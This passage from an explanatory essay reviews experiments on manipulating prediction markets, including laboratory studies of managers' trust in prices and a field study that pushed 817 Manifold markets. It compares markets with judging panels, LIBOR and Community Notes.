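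Money therefore acts as weight in a market. A newcomer can buy as much influence as she can afford, whereas under the betting-based rule of Freeman and colleagues, experts can gain weight only by forecasting well. The main defence against manipulation in a market is that anyone who pushes the price away from the evidence gives other traders a chance to profit by pushing it back.

In an early laboratory test of this defence, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) paid some traders a bonus that rose with the median trading price. These traders tried to push the price up, but the market was no less accurate than one without them, because the other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept. This was easier because they knew that manipulators were present.

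Later experiments were less reassuring. In a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter, cited in Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, manipulators made prices completely uninformative. Inexperienced observers who used those prices made forecasts that tended to point away from the truth. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan also note that markets like the one in the 2006 experiment did not combine all the traders' information even without manipulators, so they were a limited test of how much damage manipulation could do.

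### When people stop trusting the price

Choo and colleagues designed a market that worked well when everyone was honest, then studied the people who relied on it. Each session had eight traders and four "managers". One of three possible situations was true. Half the traders learned that one of the other two was false, and the rest learned that the remaining one was false, so together they had enough information to identify the truth. The managers saw only the trading prices, then voted on a policy.

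The managers each earned 400 points for choosing a policy that matched the true situation and lost 400 for choosing one that didn't. Keeping the status quo earned them 100. In some rounds, two of the traders stood to gain 1,000 points each if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

Without manipulators, the highest price matched the true situation in more than 90 per cent of markets. With manipulators, it did so in 75 per cent of markets if everyone knew about them, and in 68 per cent if people knew only that there was an even chance that manipulators were present. At those last two rates, managers who always followed the highest price could expect about 200 and 144 points respectively, still more than under the status quo.

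The managers often didn't follow the price. When they suspected manipulation but there was none, they missed 37 per cent of the possible gain from the right policy. When manipulators were present, managers earned less on average than if they had ignored the market and kept the status quo, because some managers voted for policies that the prices didn't support.

Suspicion can therefore be useful to a manipulator. Someone who wants a town to leave its levee as it is could persuade the council that others are inflating the market's flood forecast, instead of lowering the forecast herself. People may also trust a method that is more vulnerable to manipulation. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which markets withstood manipulators better than group discussions did, but participants trusted the discussions more.

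### Pushing 817 real markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how quickly traders correct a false price outside the laboratory. They used Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations at the time. The researchers randomly assigned each of 817 markets to have its price pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by the same amount or left alone.

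The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average prices in the first two groups. It was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Because the researchers assigned the bets at random, there is good evidence that the bets caused the remaining gap.

Their model suggests two reasons why traders don't fully correct a false price. Traders dislike risk, so each will stake only a limited amount on being right. In a simulation with 11 traders, this alone left about 60 per cent of the original push in place. Traders may also treat the price as evidence. The model assumes that a trader's new belief is

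λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief,

where λ measures how much she learns from the price. If λ is 0.4, a trader who believed 50 per cent and sees a price of 55 moves to 52, and now sees less reason to bet against it. If λ is 1 for everybody, nobody corrects the price at all.

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. After a week, the push had faded by 33 per cent in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17 per cent in the others. It had faded by 47 per cent in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, where traders could consult another estimate, and by 23 per cent in the rest. Both differences were only marginally significant, but the difference between markets with high and low trading in the previous 24 hours was clearer.

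A follow-up in 110 real-money markets gave broadly similar results over about a week. The researchers moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of less than $16.

The markets in the main experiment had an average of only 27 traders when the researchers placed their bets, so the results are weak evidence about a heavily traded presidential election market. The price changes they caused were also small enough to look plausible, and a larger one might have attracted more attention. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their results with an earlier experiment at racetracks, in which the effect of false bets vanished within about 20 minutes. After 60 days, the average price on Manifold was still almost 3 points from where it would have been without the bets. A shift of that size could change a decision that was already close to its threshold, but few other decisions.

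Traders can also manipulate the outcome that settles the bets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies very short-term contracts on the betting site Polymarket that paid out according to the price of a cryptocurrency. Some traders bought or sold the cryptocurrency just before settlement to make their bets pay. Polymarket later sharply reduced this manipulation by settling the contracts on an average of the price over time. Traders could no longer win by moving the price for a moment, and distorting it for longer costs more.

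### Outcomes, identities and correctors

| System | Does the true answer emerge? | Can outsiders link reports to people? | Who can correct a false report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure skating | No | Yes, except from 2002 to 2016 | Other judges, some of whom trade votes |
| Ski jumping | No | Yes | Four other judges |
| LIBOR | Rarely | Yes, to named banks | Other banks with positions of their own |
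| Community Notes | No | Usually only to an account | Any contributor, though few rate a given note |
| Prediction markets | Usually | Often only to an account | Anyone willing to bet |

Of the three, only markets are regularly settled against the true answer, so manipulators lose money when they mislead. But the loss may come too late to deter them. A trader who wants to influence a decision next month can accept losing money next year as the cost of getting her way. Traders also must not be able to change the outcome itself cheaply, which has been a problem on Polymarket.

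Attaching experts' names to their reports is useful when the people who read them want honest reports. Ski jumping's federation used judges' records to choose fair judges, while skating's national federations had the same kind of information and chose biased ones.

The number of people who could correct a false report mattered less than whether they had a reason to do so. Four ski jumping judges offset a colleague's bias, but larger skating panels did not, because some of the judges stood to gain by going along with it. Community Notes has more than a million raters, but the typical published note has fewer than 60 ratings, many of them from people who chose to rate it. X asks contributors about notes they didn't choose, so some ratings come from people who are less likely to have a stake in the answer.
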